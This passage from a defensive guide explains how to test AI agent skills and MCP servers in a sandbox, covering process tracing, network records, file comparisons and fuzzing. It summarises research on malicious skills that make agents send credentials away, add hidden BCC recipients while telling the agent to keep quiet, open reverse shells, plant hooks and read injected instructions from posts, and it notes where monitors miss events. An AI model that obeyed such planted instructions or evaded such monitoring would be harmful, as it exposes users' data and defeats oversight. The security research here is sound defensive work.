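A packet contains addresses and port numbers but no process identifier, so the tester also needs a record from the kernel, which tracks which process owns each connection. Liu and colleagues ran tcpdump, which captures packets, alongside strace, which logs system calls and the process that made each one. A tester can then match the two records on time, address and local port to trace encrypted traffic to the process that sent it. If the traffic passes through a proxy, the proxy owns the outside connection, so its log must include the tool's original port for the match to work.

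The process name may not be enough to identify the tool behind a connection. Most JavaScript servers run as "node", and a tool can start curl or a browser to send its requests, so the tester also needs the chain of parent processes.

With an MCP server, the tester can often also link a connection to a function call. Nyuway's sandbox labels each event with the event that caused it, so a reader can see which call led to a lookup. A connection that follows no call needs a different explanation, such as an update check at startup. But one of the sandbox's rules gives high severity to any network event caused by a function call, so a weather server will trigger it in normal use.

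Knowing what the process read before it connected is more informative. Ji and colleagues replaced the contents of sensitive files with markers, recorded which processes read them, and followed the data through other files and processes to any network connection. This method works even if the data is encrypted, because it tracks each process's reads and writes rather than the bytes themselves. When the researchers removed the tracking and judged skills by the final action alone, false alarms on harmless skills rose from 2% to 16%, while detection of malicious ones hardly changed. The method still needs a list of trusted destinations, or it would flag every tool that logs in with its own access key.

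### Subtracting ordinary traffic

Most connections in a run are unrelated to an attack. Package installers contact a registry, build tools send usage statistics to their makers, and many programs check for updates. In a skill test, the agent also contacts its model provider throughout the run.

SafeDep counted how often each address appeared in nearly 28 million events from more than 380,000 packages and looked for the rare ones, since ordinary installations contact the same few places. An unusual address led its analysts to eslint-config-airbnb-compat, which its static analysis had missed. They did not find the cause in the package's own code and had to search its dependencies.

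Someone vetting one tool has no such collection to compare against, but can do a control run with a harmless tool that does almost nothing, using the same procedure, environment, agent and package manager. Connections that appear in both runs probably come from the environment. Several control runs are better than one, because update checks and usage reports may not happen on every run.

Pandey and colleagues had no control run for most of their skills. Instead, they removed any process or tool name that appeared in at least half of the results, assuming it came from the agent running the skills. This correction is weaker than a control run because it keeps anything the agent does only occasionally and removes anything that most skills really do. In a smaller group of skills that did have control runs, shell use and reads of environment variables appeared in every control, so the presence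 of either event did not show whether the skill or the agent had caused it.

SafeDep found that package managers produce different startup traffic from one version to the next, so the tester has to repeat the control run after every update to keep the baseline current. SafeDep also reports that testers can't distinguish build telemetry from malware contacting its controller without inspecting the content.

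Attackers take advantage of this. Liu and colleagues found a skill called Flow Nexus that collected credentials from environment variables and sent them to an endpoint it presented as an "analytics" service. Another, Plan Refine, redirected the agent's model requests through the attacker's proxy. A tester who ignored everything that looked like usage statistics or model traffic would have missed both.

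Subtracting a specific combination of process, destination, timing and content is therefore safer than subtracting a whole category or domain. A package manager downloading files from the npm registry during installation belongs in the baseline, but subtracting all traffic to that registry would also hide a server that uploads data to it while answering a question about the weather.

### A worked example

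The following log is an invented example from a test of a weather server distributed through npm. The tester allows connections to the npm registry and the documented weather service through a logging proxy and sends all other traffic to a sinkhole.

| Time | Process | Destination | What the recorder captured | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:04 | npm, during installation | registry.npmjs.org, port 443 | 38 package downloads | Expected |
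| 0:29 | node, at startup | registry.npmjs.org, port 443 | Request for the server's latest version number | Expected |
| 0:31 | node, after a forecast call | api.weather.example, port 443 | Coordinates of Oslo sent, forecast received | Expected |
| 0:33 | node, after the same call | stats.vendor.example, port 443 | Server name only; the tool rejected the sandbox's certificate | Unexplained |
| 0:41 | curl, started by a shell under node | 203.0.113.40, port 8443, with no lookup | 2,100 unreadable bytes sent, one second after node opened a fake SSH key | Alarming |
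| 0:44 | node, after no call | Lookup of a long name ending in oast.site | No connection; the first part of the name decodes to the sandbox's user name | Alarming |

The first connection also appears in the control run. The second doesn't, but its content shows that it is an ordinary update check. The third carries out the tool's documented function.

The connection to stats.vendor.example could be harmless telemetry or data theft. The tester can search the source code for the hostname, read the vendor's privacy notice and check whether the connection stops when a documented setting turns telemetry off. If it does, that supports the harmless explanation but doesn't prove it, because the same setting could control both telemetry and theft. The tester still needs to find out what the tool sends, perhaps by reading the code that builds the request. Until then, the connection should stay on the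 list of unexplained events.

The combination of events makes the fifth entry alarming. Hard-coded addresses and curl processes have many innocent uses, but a weather tool has no reason to open an SSH key, and the transfer followed immediately. The tester cannot read the 2,100 bytes but has enough evidence to reject the tool.

The last entry involves a domain used for out-of-band testing, in which security researchers check whether a hidden request reaches a server they control. SafeDep found several such domains among the rare destinations in its data and treats them as malicious. The tool's author may have been a researcher running a test, but the tool still sends information about the user's machine to a stranger.

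### Declared and observed network use

To classify a connection, the tester has to know which endpoints the tool is supposed to contact, and few tools list them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), an analysis of threats to skills, argues that without declared endpoints, a monitor has to rely on rules of thumb to distinguish data theft from legitimate transfers, and that these will produce false alarms for skills with broad network access.

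Existing declarations are poor. A skill's author can list the tools that the agent may use without asking, but this doesn't restrict the skill to those tools. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of 6,061 skills listed any tools. Of those 770, 59% understated what the skill's files could do, and network access was one of the two capabilities most often left out. The tester should therefore use the documentation to list the expected destinations before the run, then compare that list with the recorded destinations. Undocumented network endpoints made up 47.2% of the hidden features that Liu and colleagues found in malicious skills, compared with 11.0% for obfuscated code.

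Tan and colleagues used SandScope to make a similar comparison for 33 MCP server repositories. They counted a repository as declaring egress if the name, description or registration of at least one function suggested that it could communicate with external services. They counted egress as observed if the run produced a connection attempt or an explicit sign of an outbound request.

| | Egress observed | No egress observed |
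|---|---|---|
| Egress declared | 5 | 14 |
| Egress not declared | 4 | 10 |

The 14 repositories in the upper right declared network use but showed none when run. This does not make them false alarms, because a single run may not exercise everything a server can do. The functions that use the network may have needed a login or better arguments, or SandScope may have skipped them as destructive. The tester should treat these capabilities as untested.

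The four repositories with undeclared egress need an explanation more urgently. One offered a desktop and configuration tool whose metadata did not indicate that it used the network. During the run, the monitor recorded and blocked attempted connections to an outside host that provides browser support. This may have been routine traffic from a browser component, but the block prevented anyone from seeing what the tool would have sent. In the terms of the worked example, the connections are unexplained. The repository also returned local configuration or diagnostic information to the agent, although Tan and colleagues found no byte-level match to any of the data they had planted. Some of the undeclared cases may also be mistakes by the classifier that labelled the functions.

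The ten repositories with neither kind of evidence may still contain tools that connect to the network. SandScope doesn't intercept all network traffic, and in a controlled trial it missed two programs that imitate malware contacting its controller. It logs blocked connections by host and port only when an additional monitor or network policy is active. With so few repositories, the proportions may differ considerably in another sample.

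### When the destination is legitimate

A connection's destination may reveal little. Liu and colleagues found a malicious skill, called Email Skill, whose instructions told the agent to add an attacker's address to the BCC field, which sends a copy that the other recipients cannot see. The instructions also told the agent not to ask the user for permission or mention the copy in conversation.

If the agent sends such a message through the user's normal mail provider, the lookup, address, port, server name and process are the same as for a legitimate message. The provider delivers the attacker's copy from its own servers, outside the sandbox. A control run with a legitimate mail skill would contact the same host, so baseline subtraction would remove the evidence, and a list of permitted hosts would let the message through.

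The tester has to look at the recipients. A decrypting proxy can show them, and so can a stand-in such as the fake Gmail command if it logs what it receives. The tester asks the agent to send a message to one known address and compares the complete recipient list with the request. Checking the intended recipient's inbox isn't enough, because the BCC address doesn't appear there. The tester should also try a message to several people, because the instruction is under the heading "Multiple Recipients" in the published excerpt and an agent may follow it in one case but not the other.

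The same problem arises with any service on which the attacker can open an account. Liu and colleagues also describe Lark Agent, a skill with a configuration file that used the attacker's login details to connect the agent to the attacker's workspace. If the user's workspace is on the same service, a log of hosts does not show which of the two the agent connected to. For file storage, code hosting and messaging tools, the record therefore needs to include the account, folder or channel that received the data, as well as the data itself.

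## Tracing which process did what, and how the run ended

One connection in the weather server's log was alarming partly because of its origin. The tool's process had started a shell, the shell had started curl, and curl had made the connection. To trace such a chain, the tester needs to record every process in the run and the process that started it.

### Building the process tree

Linux starts a program in two steps. A running process calls fork, or the more flexible clone, to create a near copy of itself. The copy then usually calls exec, which logs show as execve, to replace its program with a different one. Every process has a numeric process identifier (PID), and the kernel also stores its parent's PID. Linking each child to its parent gives the process tree.

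A process can fork without calling exec, as when a server forks copies of itself. It can also call exec without forking, in which case it keeps its PID but becomes a different program. A shell script can turn into a Python program this way, and a tree with only one name per process would then omit the shell.

The stored parent can also change, because another process adopts the child if its parent exits first. According to the Linux manual page *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)*, the adopter can be the nearest living ancestor that has registered as a "subreaper", and the child's parent number changes to match. Without a subreaper, the child goes to PID 1, the first process on the system. A container numbers its processes separately, and orphans there go to the container's own PID 1 (Kerrisk, *pid_namespaces.7*).

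Many legitimate programs run in the background by starting a child that starts a grandchild and exits, leaving PID 1 to adopt the grandchild. Poettering (2012) explained in *prctl*, a change to the Linux kernel, that service managers lost track of their services this way, and introduced subreapers to fix it. A tester who lists the processes at the end of a run has the same problem, because the grandchild appears under PID 1 with no visible link to the tool. Clone also has an option that makes the creator's parent the recorded parent of the new process, as the Linux man-pages explain.

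The tester should therefore build the tree from creation events as they happen:

1. Keep a list of live processes that links each PID to one node of the tree. Start with the tool's first process.
2. When a process calls fork or clone, add a node for the child under the node of the caller, labelled with the child's PID and start time. Clone also creates threads, which belong to an existing process and need no node.
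3. When a process calls exec, add the new program and its arguments to the history of its node.
4. Attach every file and network event to the node that the live list gives for that PID.
5. When a process exits, write the time and exit status on its node and take its PID off the live list. Leave its children where they are, whichever process adopts them.
6. When the run ends, report every process still on the live list as a survivor.

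Linux reuses PIDs after processes exit, so two unrelated programs in a long run may both have had PID 412. They get separate nodes in the tree because the first leaves the live list before the second joins it. If the recorder missed the first exit, a new process with a PID already on the list shows that the old one has ended, and the tester can mark its ending as unknown. Events can also arrive slightly out of order. The event for a child opening a file may arrive before the event for the child's creation, so the program that builds the tree should briefly hold events from unknown PIDs before reporting them.

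The tester can also use the control group that caps a tool's memory and processor time to check the process tree for gaps. A new process starts in its creator's group and stays there after adoption, and a process without administrative rights normally can't move itself out. The tester can put the tool in its own group and get a list of the group's members from the kernel at any time. If a member is missing from the tree, the recorder missed an event.

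A group doesn't show which process started which. It also misses programs that the tool asks an existing service to start, such as a job handed to the system's scheduler, because those belong to the service's group. This is a good reason to record the whole disposable virtual machine, not only the tool's container.

### Three ways to record system calls

The oldest common recorder is strace, which uses ptrace, the kernel's debugging interface. The kernel pauses the program at the start and end of each system call so strace can record the arguments and result. With the -f option, it also follows child processes. Liu and colleagues used this option, as did Guo and colleagues when they checked generated attacks.

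The Linux audit system works inside the kernel. An administrator loads rules that name the system calls to record, and the kernel passes matching events to a logging program called auditd. The tester may have to join several records for one call, such as one for the call itself, one for its command line and one for the file path.

Recorders based on eBPF collect only the fields they need from each kernel event. Falco, an open-source example, checks each event against rules as it arrives.

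| | strace | Audit system | eBPF recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The program the tester starts and, with -f, its descendants | Any process on the machine, for the calls named in the rules | Any process on the machine, for the events the recorder attaches to |
| Slowdown | High for programs that make many calls | Moderate, rising with the number of matching calls | Usually low |
| Privileges | None beyond those of the user running the tool | Administrator | Administrator, with a suitable kernel |
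| Ease of evasion | Fairly easy, because a program can notice a debugger | Hard without administrator rights, though a flood of events can cause losses | Hard without administrator rights, though a flood of events can cause losses |

For a single tool on a disposable machine, strace is a reasonable start because it needs little preparation and gives detailed output. Its slowdown matters more when a tool has a time limit or starts many programs. An eBPF recorder suits those cases better but takes more work to set up. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* reports that its eBPF analysis needs a manually built image and runs only on Linux.

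All three record only a program's interactions with the kernel. A program normally receives its environment variables when it starts and reads them from its own memory, so looking up a password there involves no system call. Collecting credentials from the environment was one of the most common techniques in the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious. A tester will usually notice this only when a canary from the environment appears in a file, a command line or a message.

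The tester's choice of which events to record creates other gaps. Liu and colleagues limited strace to calls that involve the network or a file name. This keeps the log readable, but leaves out calls that operate on files and connections the program has already opened. Programs can also ask the kernel to do some operations in more than one way, and a recorder that covers only the usual way misses the others.

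The sandbox can also hide events. Under gVisor, the tool's system calls go to gVisor's kernel, so a recorder on the host captures gVisor's activity and little about the tool. Package Analysis solves this by taking the system-call log from inside the sandbox.

### A calculator that starts a shell

The script in the math-calculator skill shows how these records fit together. Guo and colleagues reproduce its code, which is almost identical to a reverse shell in an older PyPI package. The script opens a network socket, connects to the attacker's address on port 4444, and starts an interactive shell. A run with a sinkhole should produce the following record. The PIDs are invented, an address reserved for documentation replaces the attacker's, and the agent's own traffic is left out.

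```
PROCESS TREE            SYSTEM CALLS                       NETWORK RECORD

agent (400)
└─ bash (412)           execve bash
   └─ python3 (413)     execve python3 calculate.py
                        socket
                        connect 203.0.113.7, port 4444     opens, with no DNS lookup
                        dup2, three times
      └─ sh (414)       execve /bin/sh -i                  a shell prompt goes out
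                        read                               stays open, waiting
```

The three dup2 calls connect the script's standard input, output and error to the network socket. The shell inherits these connections, so it runs whatever the stranger's machine sends as commands and returns the results over the same socket. An interactive shell also prints a prompt, which the sinkhole receives. A log of only network calls and file names would omit dup2, and the tester would have to infer the link between the shell and the socket from the prompt and the order of events.

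The shell appears in the record only if the sinkhole accepts the connection. In a container with no network, connect fails and Python stops with an error before reaching the line that starts the shell, so a tester who looked only for unexpected shells would find none.

Now suppose that another calculator skill uses bc, a standard command-line calculator, for very large numbers:

```
PROCESS TREE            SYSTEM CALLS                       NETWORK RECORD

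agent (500)
└─ bash (512)           execve bash
   └─ python3 (513)     execve python3 bignum.py
                        pipe, twice
      └─ sh, then bc    execve /bin/sh -c "bc -q"          none
         (514)          execve bc
                        read, write, exit with status 0
```

Both trees contain a shell under a Python script, as well as the command shell that the agent uses to run scripts, so a rule against shells would flag both skills. The important difference is where the shell under the script gets its input. In the honest skill, the Python script pipes it the user's sum. That shell also receives one fixed command, runs a program that fits the skill's purpose and ends within milliseconds. In math-calculator, the shell receives no command from the script and waits for a stranger to send one.

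None of these differences is enough alone. A malicious script could pass commands between the network and an ordinary pipe, so the tester should also check the network connections of the shell's parent process. A legitimate remote-administration tool may connect a shell to the network because its users want it to. Liu and colleagues found that most of the skills that their sandbox flagged but reviewers did not confirm as malicious were benign tools with security-related functions, such as penetration-testing utilities and credential managers. The tester should therefore check that the tool's documentation explains both the shell and who controls it.

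### AgentSpy

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, October 2026) applies this kind of tracing to whole agent sessions. It runs a coding agent in a small virtual machine with a full Ubuntu system and records the agent and every process it starts. One analysis uses system calls logged by the audit system and host names supplied by Zeek, a network monitor. The security analysis uses only Falco, with AgentSpy's own rules in place of the standard ones.

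The paper argues for recording from outside mainly because the agent's log lists only the agent's own actions. In its example, an attacker adds a line to a citation-management skill that tells the agent to refresh a cache before reporting. The agent runs a script called sync_cache.sh, and its log contains one command with exit status 0. The system calls show that the script started curl, which opened the user's private SSH key and connected to an undocumented host.

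The script then uses exec to replace itself with the Python program that checks the citations. The user gets the expected result, and the exit status comes from the citation check. If a tester drew the process tree using each process's last program name, curl would appear as a child of the legitimate checking program.

AgentSpy's security rules each test a single system call, and fall into four classes:

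- reading credentials or other secrets
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's working folder
- running programs from untrusted locations, or gaining privileges
- contacting domains that are not on the task's list of permitted hosts

Both of curl's actions in the example would raise an alert listing the rule, the process, its command line and its working directory. For math-calculator, the network rule should match the outgoing connection, but none of the four classes covers starting an ordinary shell. This omission is sensible for coding agents, which start shells all the time.

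The researchers tested the rules on one script from each of five attack categories: data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and backdoors. They ran each task five times with an instruction that led the agent to the malicious script and five times without that instruction. With the instruction, the agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those attacks. It raised no alert in the other 32 runs.

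All four misses involved the backdoor. Its script added a remote address to the settings of a Git repository, where programmers keep versions of their code, so that a later upload could go to the attacker. The agent uploaded nothing during the test and had permission to write to the folder containing the changed settings, so no rule matched.

The result is good evidence for simple rules, but the 78% detection rate depends heavily on the choice of five scripts. The absence of false alarms also doesn't show that a skill is safe to approve. In the 25 runs without the instruction, the malicious script was normally still in the skill's folder, and in seven others the agent had the instruction but did not carry out the attack. AgentSpy correctly raised no alarm in those runs because nothing bad had happened, but a tester who approved the skill after one of them would have approved a skill containing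 malware.

A second analysis in AgentSpy helps find such unused parts. It records the commands, files and hosts that a run used, and calculates the share of the skill's files that the agent read, wrote or executed. In three runs of a citation task with the unmodified skill, the agent used one, one and two of the skill's 14 files, yet passed every test of the answer. A tester can likewise list the files that no process opened and treat them as untested.

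Bühler and colleagues link every command, file and host directly to the run rather than using a process tree, because PIDs change each time and would make runs hard to compare. Their graph shows what two runs had in common, but not which process was responsible for each action. For vetting, it makes sense to keep both, using the graph to find an unusual host and the tree to trace the connection to a process.

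Even the process tree cannot always show whether a skill prompted the agent's action. In one of the three citation runs, the agent used curl to search Bing and DuckDuckGo, although the skill had not told it to. If a malicious skill's text had told it to, the tree would look the same, with the agent's shell above curl. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to compare the skill's text and the agent's log with the sandbox record, and repeat the task without the skill.

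To measure how much monitoring slows an agent, the researchers ran each of twelve combinations of model and task ten times with monitoring and ten times without. They found no significant difference in any combination. In one security task, the median time was 141 seconds with Falco and 107 without it. In another, it was 336 with and 361 without. Monitoring cannot have made the agent faster, so these gaps mostly reflect how much its runs vary. The experiment was too small to measure a modest slowdown, but it suggests that one would matter little in an agent session. It is weaker evidence about a tool that makes millions of system calls without waiting for a model.

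AgentSpy starts recording after the last preparation step, so that dependency installation doesn't count as the agent's behaviour. Anyone adapting it to vet new tools should start the recorder before installation.

### Exit codes, crashes and time limits

A Linux process ends when it exits or when a signal kills it. A process that exits gives the kernel a status from 0 to 255. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means an error, but the program sets the number and can return 0 after failing or stealing data. Signals are numbered notices from the kernel or another process, such as SIGTERM, which requests termination, and SIGKILL, which a program cannot block or ignore.

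Shells report death by signal as 128 plus the signal's number, so SIGKILL, number 9, becomes 137. A program can also exit normally with code 137, and the shell reports both cases the same way. The kernel's record distinguishes them, so a driver should save it for each process in the tree, not just the server.

| Recorded ending | Common explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Status 0, after the driver closed the input | Orderly shutdown | Surviving processes and changed files |
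| Status 0, before any function ran | Missing setting, wrong start command, or a choice not to run | Error output and the last system calls |
| Status 1 or another small number | The program reported an error | Error output |
| Status 127 from a shell | The shell could not find a command | Missing dependencies |
| SIGSEGV (139 in a shell) | Crash after an invalid memory access | The last input the tool received |
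| SIGKILL (137 in a shell) | The driver or the kernel killed the process | The driver's log and the count of out-of-memory kills |
| No exit before the time limit | Hang, slow work, or a process waiting for commands | Open connections and the process tree |

A crash on ordinary input usually points to a fault, while a crash on hostile input may point to a bug that an attacker could exploit. The tester should keep the exact input in either case, because the maintainer will need it to reproduce the crash.

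When a control group reaches its memory limit and the kernel cannot free enough memory, the kernel kills a process in the group with SIGKILL. That process may be a child that was converting a large file, while the server continues and returns a vague error. The kernel counts these kills for each group, so the tester can tell them from a kill by the driver. A run that ended this way reveals little about the tool's later behaviour, so it is worth repeating with more memory.

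Before killing a process that has run out of time, the driver should save the process tree, the open connections and the list of open files. Liu and colleagues gave each container 2 GB of memory and stopped it after 60 seconds. Math-calculator could easily reach such a time limit, because its script waits for the shell to finish and the shell waits for commands. AgentSpy still analyses a run after the agent fails or times out, because a partial run also contains behaviour.

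A function call that times out may keep running on the server. According to the MCP Python SDK's *Migration Guide*, version 1 of this widely used library sent the server nothing when the client's time limit passed, so the function kept running, whereas version 2 sends a cancellation message. If a driver uses version 1 and moves on to the next function, a late connection from the first call may appear in the log under the second.

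To shut down normally, the driver closes the server's standard input and kills the process only if it keeps running, in line with the current Model Context Protocol specification. On Linux, killing the process typically means sending SIGTERM and then SIGKILL. Servers should exit promptly when their input closes, but they may also end the session themselves by closing their output and exiting.

A server that needs SIGKILL every time is not behaving as the specification recommends. This may be an ordinary bug, since a thread still waiting for input can keep a program alive. The server may also have been delaying its exit to finish something, such as saving data, so the tester should check what it did between the closed input and the kill.

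Under the specification, a client should also restart a server that exits unexpectedly, and may retry the lost requests. This is convenient in daily use but can distort a test, because a server that crashes after every call might appear to work, and a retried call might send the same email twice. The test driver should leave automatic restarts off, or at least record each new process and every repeated request.

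### Processes and files that outlast the tool

After the server exits, the tester should list the processes remaining in its control group before any clean-up. Some client libraries kill leftover child processes automatically, which could remove the evidence. If the server is the container's PID 1, the kernel kills every other process in the container when the server exits. A small supervisor should therefore run as PID 1 and start the server as its child, so that surviving processes remain visible. The supervisor can also adopt orphaned processes and collect their exit statuses.

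A process that keeps running after the tool exits can be harmless. Build tools keep helpers running to speed up the next build, and browser tools sometimes leave a browser open. The tester should check whether the documentation mentions the process, which files and connections it has open, and whether a second shutdown command ends it. An undocumented process with a network connection is much more suspicious. Liu and colleagues found a skill called pptx that launched a reverse shell every 30 seconds, and another that used nohup, a command that keeps a program running after its session closes.

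A tool can also arrange to start again later without leaving a process behind. Guo and colleagues' persistence category covers three common places on Linux: cron, which runs jobs on a schedule; .bashrc, a file of commands that the shell runs when it opens; and systemd, which starts services. A tool can write to the user's own versions of these without administrator rights. A backup tool, unlike a calculator, may have a good reason to add a scheduled job, but it should say so and let the user remove it.

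Agent settings give attackers a similar opportunity. Some agents support hooks, commands that run automatically before or after the agent uses a tool. Liu and colleagues describe Hooks Automation, a skill that used hooks to monitor every action, send results to outside servers and copy the agent's memory when a session ended. An attacker may also add an MCP server to the agent's configuration, or start the agent with a setting that turns off its permission checks. These changes affect the agent's work with every other tool, and removing the skill's folder may not undo them.

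To find changes like these, the tester compares the disk before and after the run:

1. Before installation, record each file's path, owner, permissions and hash, a short code calculated from its contents.
2. Repeat this after installation, and again after the tool has exited.
3. List the files that the tool added, changed or deleted, and subtract the changes that also occur in a control run.
4. Explain the rest, starting with startup files, scheduled jobs, agent settings and programs.

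Keeping one list of files changed during installation and another of files changed during use helps show which step made a change. Hashes detect changes more reliably than modification dates, because a program can set a file's date back. Docker can list changed files, but it leaves out folders mounted from outside the container, which often include the agent's working folder.

This comparison would have exposed the backdoor that AgentSpy missed. The new Git address broke none of the four rules, but the repository's settings file had changed, and a reviewer could ask why the task needed that. The comparison can't detect that a tool read a file, such as an SSH key, or that it created a file and deleted it during the run. The file events in the trace can show both.

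A restart shows whether a changed file has any effect. The tester shuts the machine down, starts it again from the same changed disk and records what happens before anyone uses the tool. They then open a new shell and start a new agent session with an unrelated task. If a process or connection from the first run reappears, something on the disk brought it back, and the process tree should show whether cron, the shell or an agent hook started it.

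This test usually needs a virtual machine. Containers often run neither cron nor systemd, so a malicious job could sit in the right folder and never start. The new agent session matters too, since Liu and colleagues report that their single-session tests missed attacks that stored a payload in one session and ran it in a later one.

### An early, clean exit

Suppose a server starts, reads a few files, contacts nothing and exits with status 0 after half a second. Its process tree has one entry, and the file comparison shows no changes. Like the record of a tool that never starts, this one is not evidence of safety.

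The most likely cause is a missing access key or a faulty start command. The server's standard error output often contains the reason, but under the Model Context Protocol, clients should not treat text there as proof of an error.

A fault can also affect only part of a run. In one of AgentSpy's citation tests, the agent ran the skill's Google Scholar script, but a missing Python library stopped the script before its search code ran. The system record shows that the script read its own file and contacted no host. The agent then finished the task another way and passed all nine tests, so a tester who checked only the final answer could easily conclude that the script had run safely.

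The tool may also have detected the test environment and, by design, done nothing. The trace can help distinguish this from ordinary causes, because the last few system calls before an exit often show what the program was looking for. A failed attempt to open a configuration file suggests a missing setting. A check of the machine's name or hardware immediately before an exit is more suspicious, although licensing software makes similar checks.

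Whatever the cause, the verdict stays inconclusive until the server answers calls in a repeat run, with any missing key or library supplied.

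## Finding exploitation bugs in honest tools

An ordinary run rarely exposes a security bug in an honest tool, because only hostile input triggers it. Lanhu-mcp, a server for managing project messages, takes a web address from the caller, extracts a project number from it and puts the value into a file path without checking that it is a number. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) used their testing system of the same name to show that a caller could supply part of a path instead and read files elsewhere on the machine. A tester who only asked for the messages of real projects would have missed the bug, because the server would have opened the right files.

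The tester therefore has to send hostile values, as an attacker could through text that the agent reads. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a social media post with instructions for any agent reading it to open a local settings file and email the contents to the attacker. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) found a more direct route, which was to write a complete function call as text and ask the model to repeat it. In all six agent frameworks they tried, the software around the model treated the repeated text as a real call, which would let an attacker choose both the function and its arguments.

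### Three bugs and the effects that prove them

Command injection occurs when a server inserts a caller's text into a command line and passes it to a shell. Some characters have a special meaning to the shell, so a hostile value can end the intended command and start another. The tester checks for this by sending a value that would start a harmless program with a unique marker among its arguments. If that program appears under the server in the process tree with the marker, the injection worked. An unexpected shell is weaker evidence because many honest servers start one.

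The file-writing function in Bytebot, a popular agent for operating a desktop computer, inserts the destination path into shell commands that run with administrator rights. Sun and colleagues showed that a crafted path could open a reverse shell with full control of Bytebot's container. Even after an ordinary call to this function, the process tree should show a shell command containing the requested path. That doesn't prove there is a bug, but it makes the path a good place to test hostile input.

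To test for path traversal, the tester puts a canary file outside the permitted folder and requests it by a path that leads there. An entry in the system-call log showing that the server opened the canary confirms the bug. If the reply includes the canary's contents, an attacker could read them too. An attempt that fails because the file doesn't exist still matters, since the server should have rejected the path before trying to open it. For functions that write or delete files, the evidence is a new marker file or a missing canary.

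In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes the server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. This is dangerous because the server may be able to reach services that the attacker can't, such as those on the same machine or a cloud provider's metadata service, which can return credentials. To test for this, the tester runs a listener inside the sandbox and puts its address, with a unique path, into a function call. A request for that path proves that the server connected to the listener.

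Some tools are supposed to fetch any web page they are given, so the listener needs an address that they should refuse. Ananto and colleagues found a WordPress server that fetched a caller's site address without restriction, and the log records the server connecting to port 8080 on its own machine. Their system missed this bug in normal use because the language model that chose the checks for each function picked a monitor that works only for Python, and the server was written in JavaScript. The researchers found the bug when they switched on every check.

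### Why an effect is better evidence than an error message

Suppose a tester sends a hostile path and the server replies "file not found". The server may have rejected the path, or it may have tried to open it and found nothing there. Only the second case is a bug. A system-call log can distinguish the two because it shows whether the server tried to open a file outside its folder.

Someone testing a remote server has no such log. *Exposed by Design* accepted repeated input, unusual delays and revealing error messages as signs of injection. In one SSRF case, the server took 11.9 seconds to answer instead of the usual 0.3. It may have been trying to contact an address it couldn't reach, but an overloaded server could also be slow. Repeated input is even weaker evidence, since a harmless server may quote an invalid customer name in its error message. In a sandbox, the tester can check the network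 record to see which address the server tried to contact.

*Agent Smith in Action* reports that a rival scanner mistook ordinary error messages for information leaks. Analysts checked 150 reports that the paper's own system produced for a sample of 100 servers, and reproduced the predicted effect in 124. Some of the other 26 remain untested because they needed a login or storage service that the analysts didn't have.

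Tests of ToFu measure more directly what recording adds. ToFu is a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by sending many varied inputs. Ordinary fuzzers look mainly for crashes, but a server can return the wrong file without crashing, so ToFu also monitors the Python functions that open files, start programs and make connections. Without these monitors, its findings in Python servers fell from 169 to 107. The count for JavaScript servers, which had no such monitors, barely changed. Nobody had checked these particular findings by hand, so some of the lost ones may have been false alarms.

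In the main study, Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu on 273 MCP servers and got 508 possible bugs. They rejected 103 after review and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs in 118 servers, or 43% of those tested. In 115 cases, the server merely repeated hostile text without making it safe, and in another 58, an attacker could insert false entries into a log, so 43% is not the share of servers that would let an attacker take over the machine. The three bug classes described above accounted for 74 bugs: 64 path traversals, seven SSRF bugs and three command injections.

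A recorded effect also isn't a bug if the tool exists to produce it. One server in the comparison has a function that runs AppleScript, a language for controlling Mac applications. VIPER-MCP had an agent use this function to read a system file and counted that as an exploit. ToFu ran the same function more than 2,000 times without raising an alert, because running scripts is its documented purpose. Sun and colleagues exclude such tools in principle, but when Ananto and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP, four of its 11 confirmed exploits were in functions meant to run code or commands. Testers should therefore write down what a function is allowed to do before attacking it, so that the verdict doesn't depend on how alarming the result looks.

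### Sending hostile input directly or through an agent

VIPER-MCP first searches the source code for ways that an argument can reach a dangerous operation. It then writes requests in ordinary language, has an agent act on them and revises them based on what the server did. Many attacks fail at first because the agent cleans up the hostile value. With lanhu-mcp, the agent kept restoring a plausible project number, and the hostile path got through only in the fourth round. With context-sync, a server that runs Git commands, the agent escaped or removed the characters needed for a command injection. The value arrived intact only after several more rewordings, and the injected command produced a visible effect in the eighth round.

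A tester who stopped after one attempt would have missed the vulnerabilities in two servers. A test can also miss a bug because the agent chooses a harmless value. On a server for the Directus content-management system, VIPER-MCP's agent tried an ordinary public address and confirmed no vulnerability, while ToFu sent hostile addresses directly and found an SSRF bug.

It makes sense to start with the driver, because it sends exactly the value the tester chose. A second test through the agent shows whether the organisation's current setup would pass that value on. If the agent refuses, the bug is still there, and a different model or a better-worded request may trigger it.

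VIPER-MCP checked 39,884 code repositories and found 106 previously unknown flaws, each with an observed effect. By the time of the paper, 67 had been listed in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In a separate test, it flagged 120 of 130 vulnerable servers and none of 130 servers in which two experts had found no flaw of the relevant kinds. The detection rate is somewhat inflated because VIPER-MCP had itself discovered 67 of the vulnerable servers. If it found all of those again, it caught 53 of the other 63, or 84%. Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to bug classes that VIPER-MCP doesn't yet cover, such as SQL injection, in which hostile text changes a database query.

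To expose a bug, hostile input has to reach the vulnerable code as well as the server. ToFu called all 123 functions of a server for the Sitecore content-management system, but only one succeeded because the others failed at login. Ananto and colleagues also examined the servers that other scanners flagged and ToFu did not. About 63% of these servers failed to start, hung or rejected every input before their main code ran. Supplying a working test account may therefore reveal more bugs than testing for longer. ToFu found 231 of the 253 bugs within its standard minute per function, although only 34 servers also had a longer run.

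This kind of testing can damage the machine it runs on, even when every tool is honest. During the ToFu experiments, one server deleted files outside its workspace, another closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened, and a third started processes without limit.

### Nine detections out of nine

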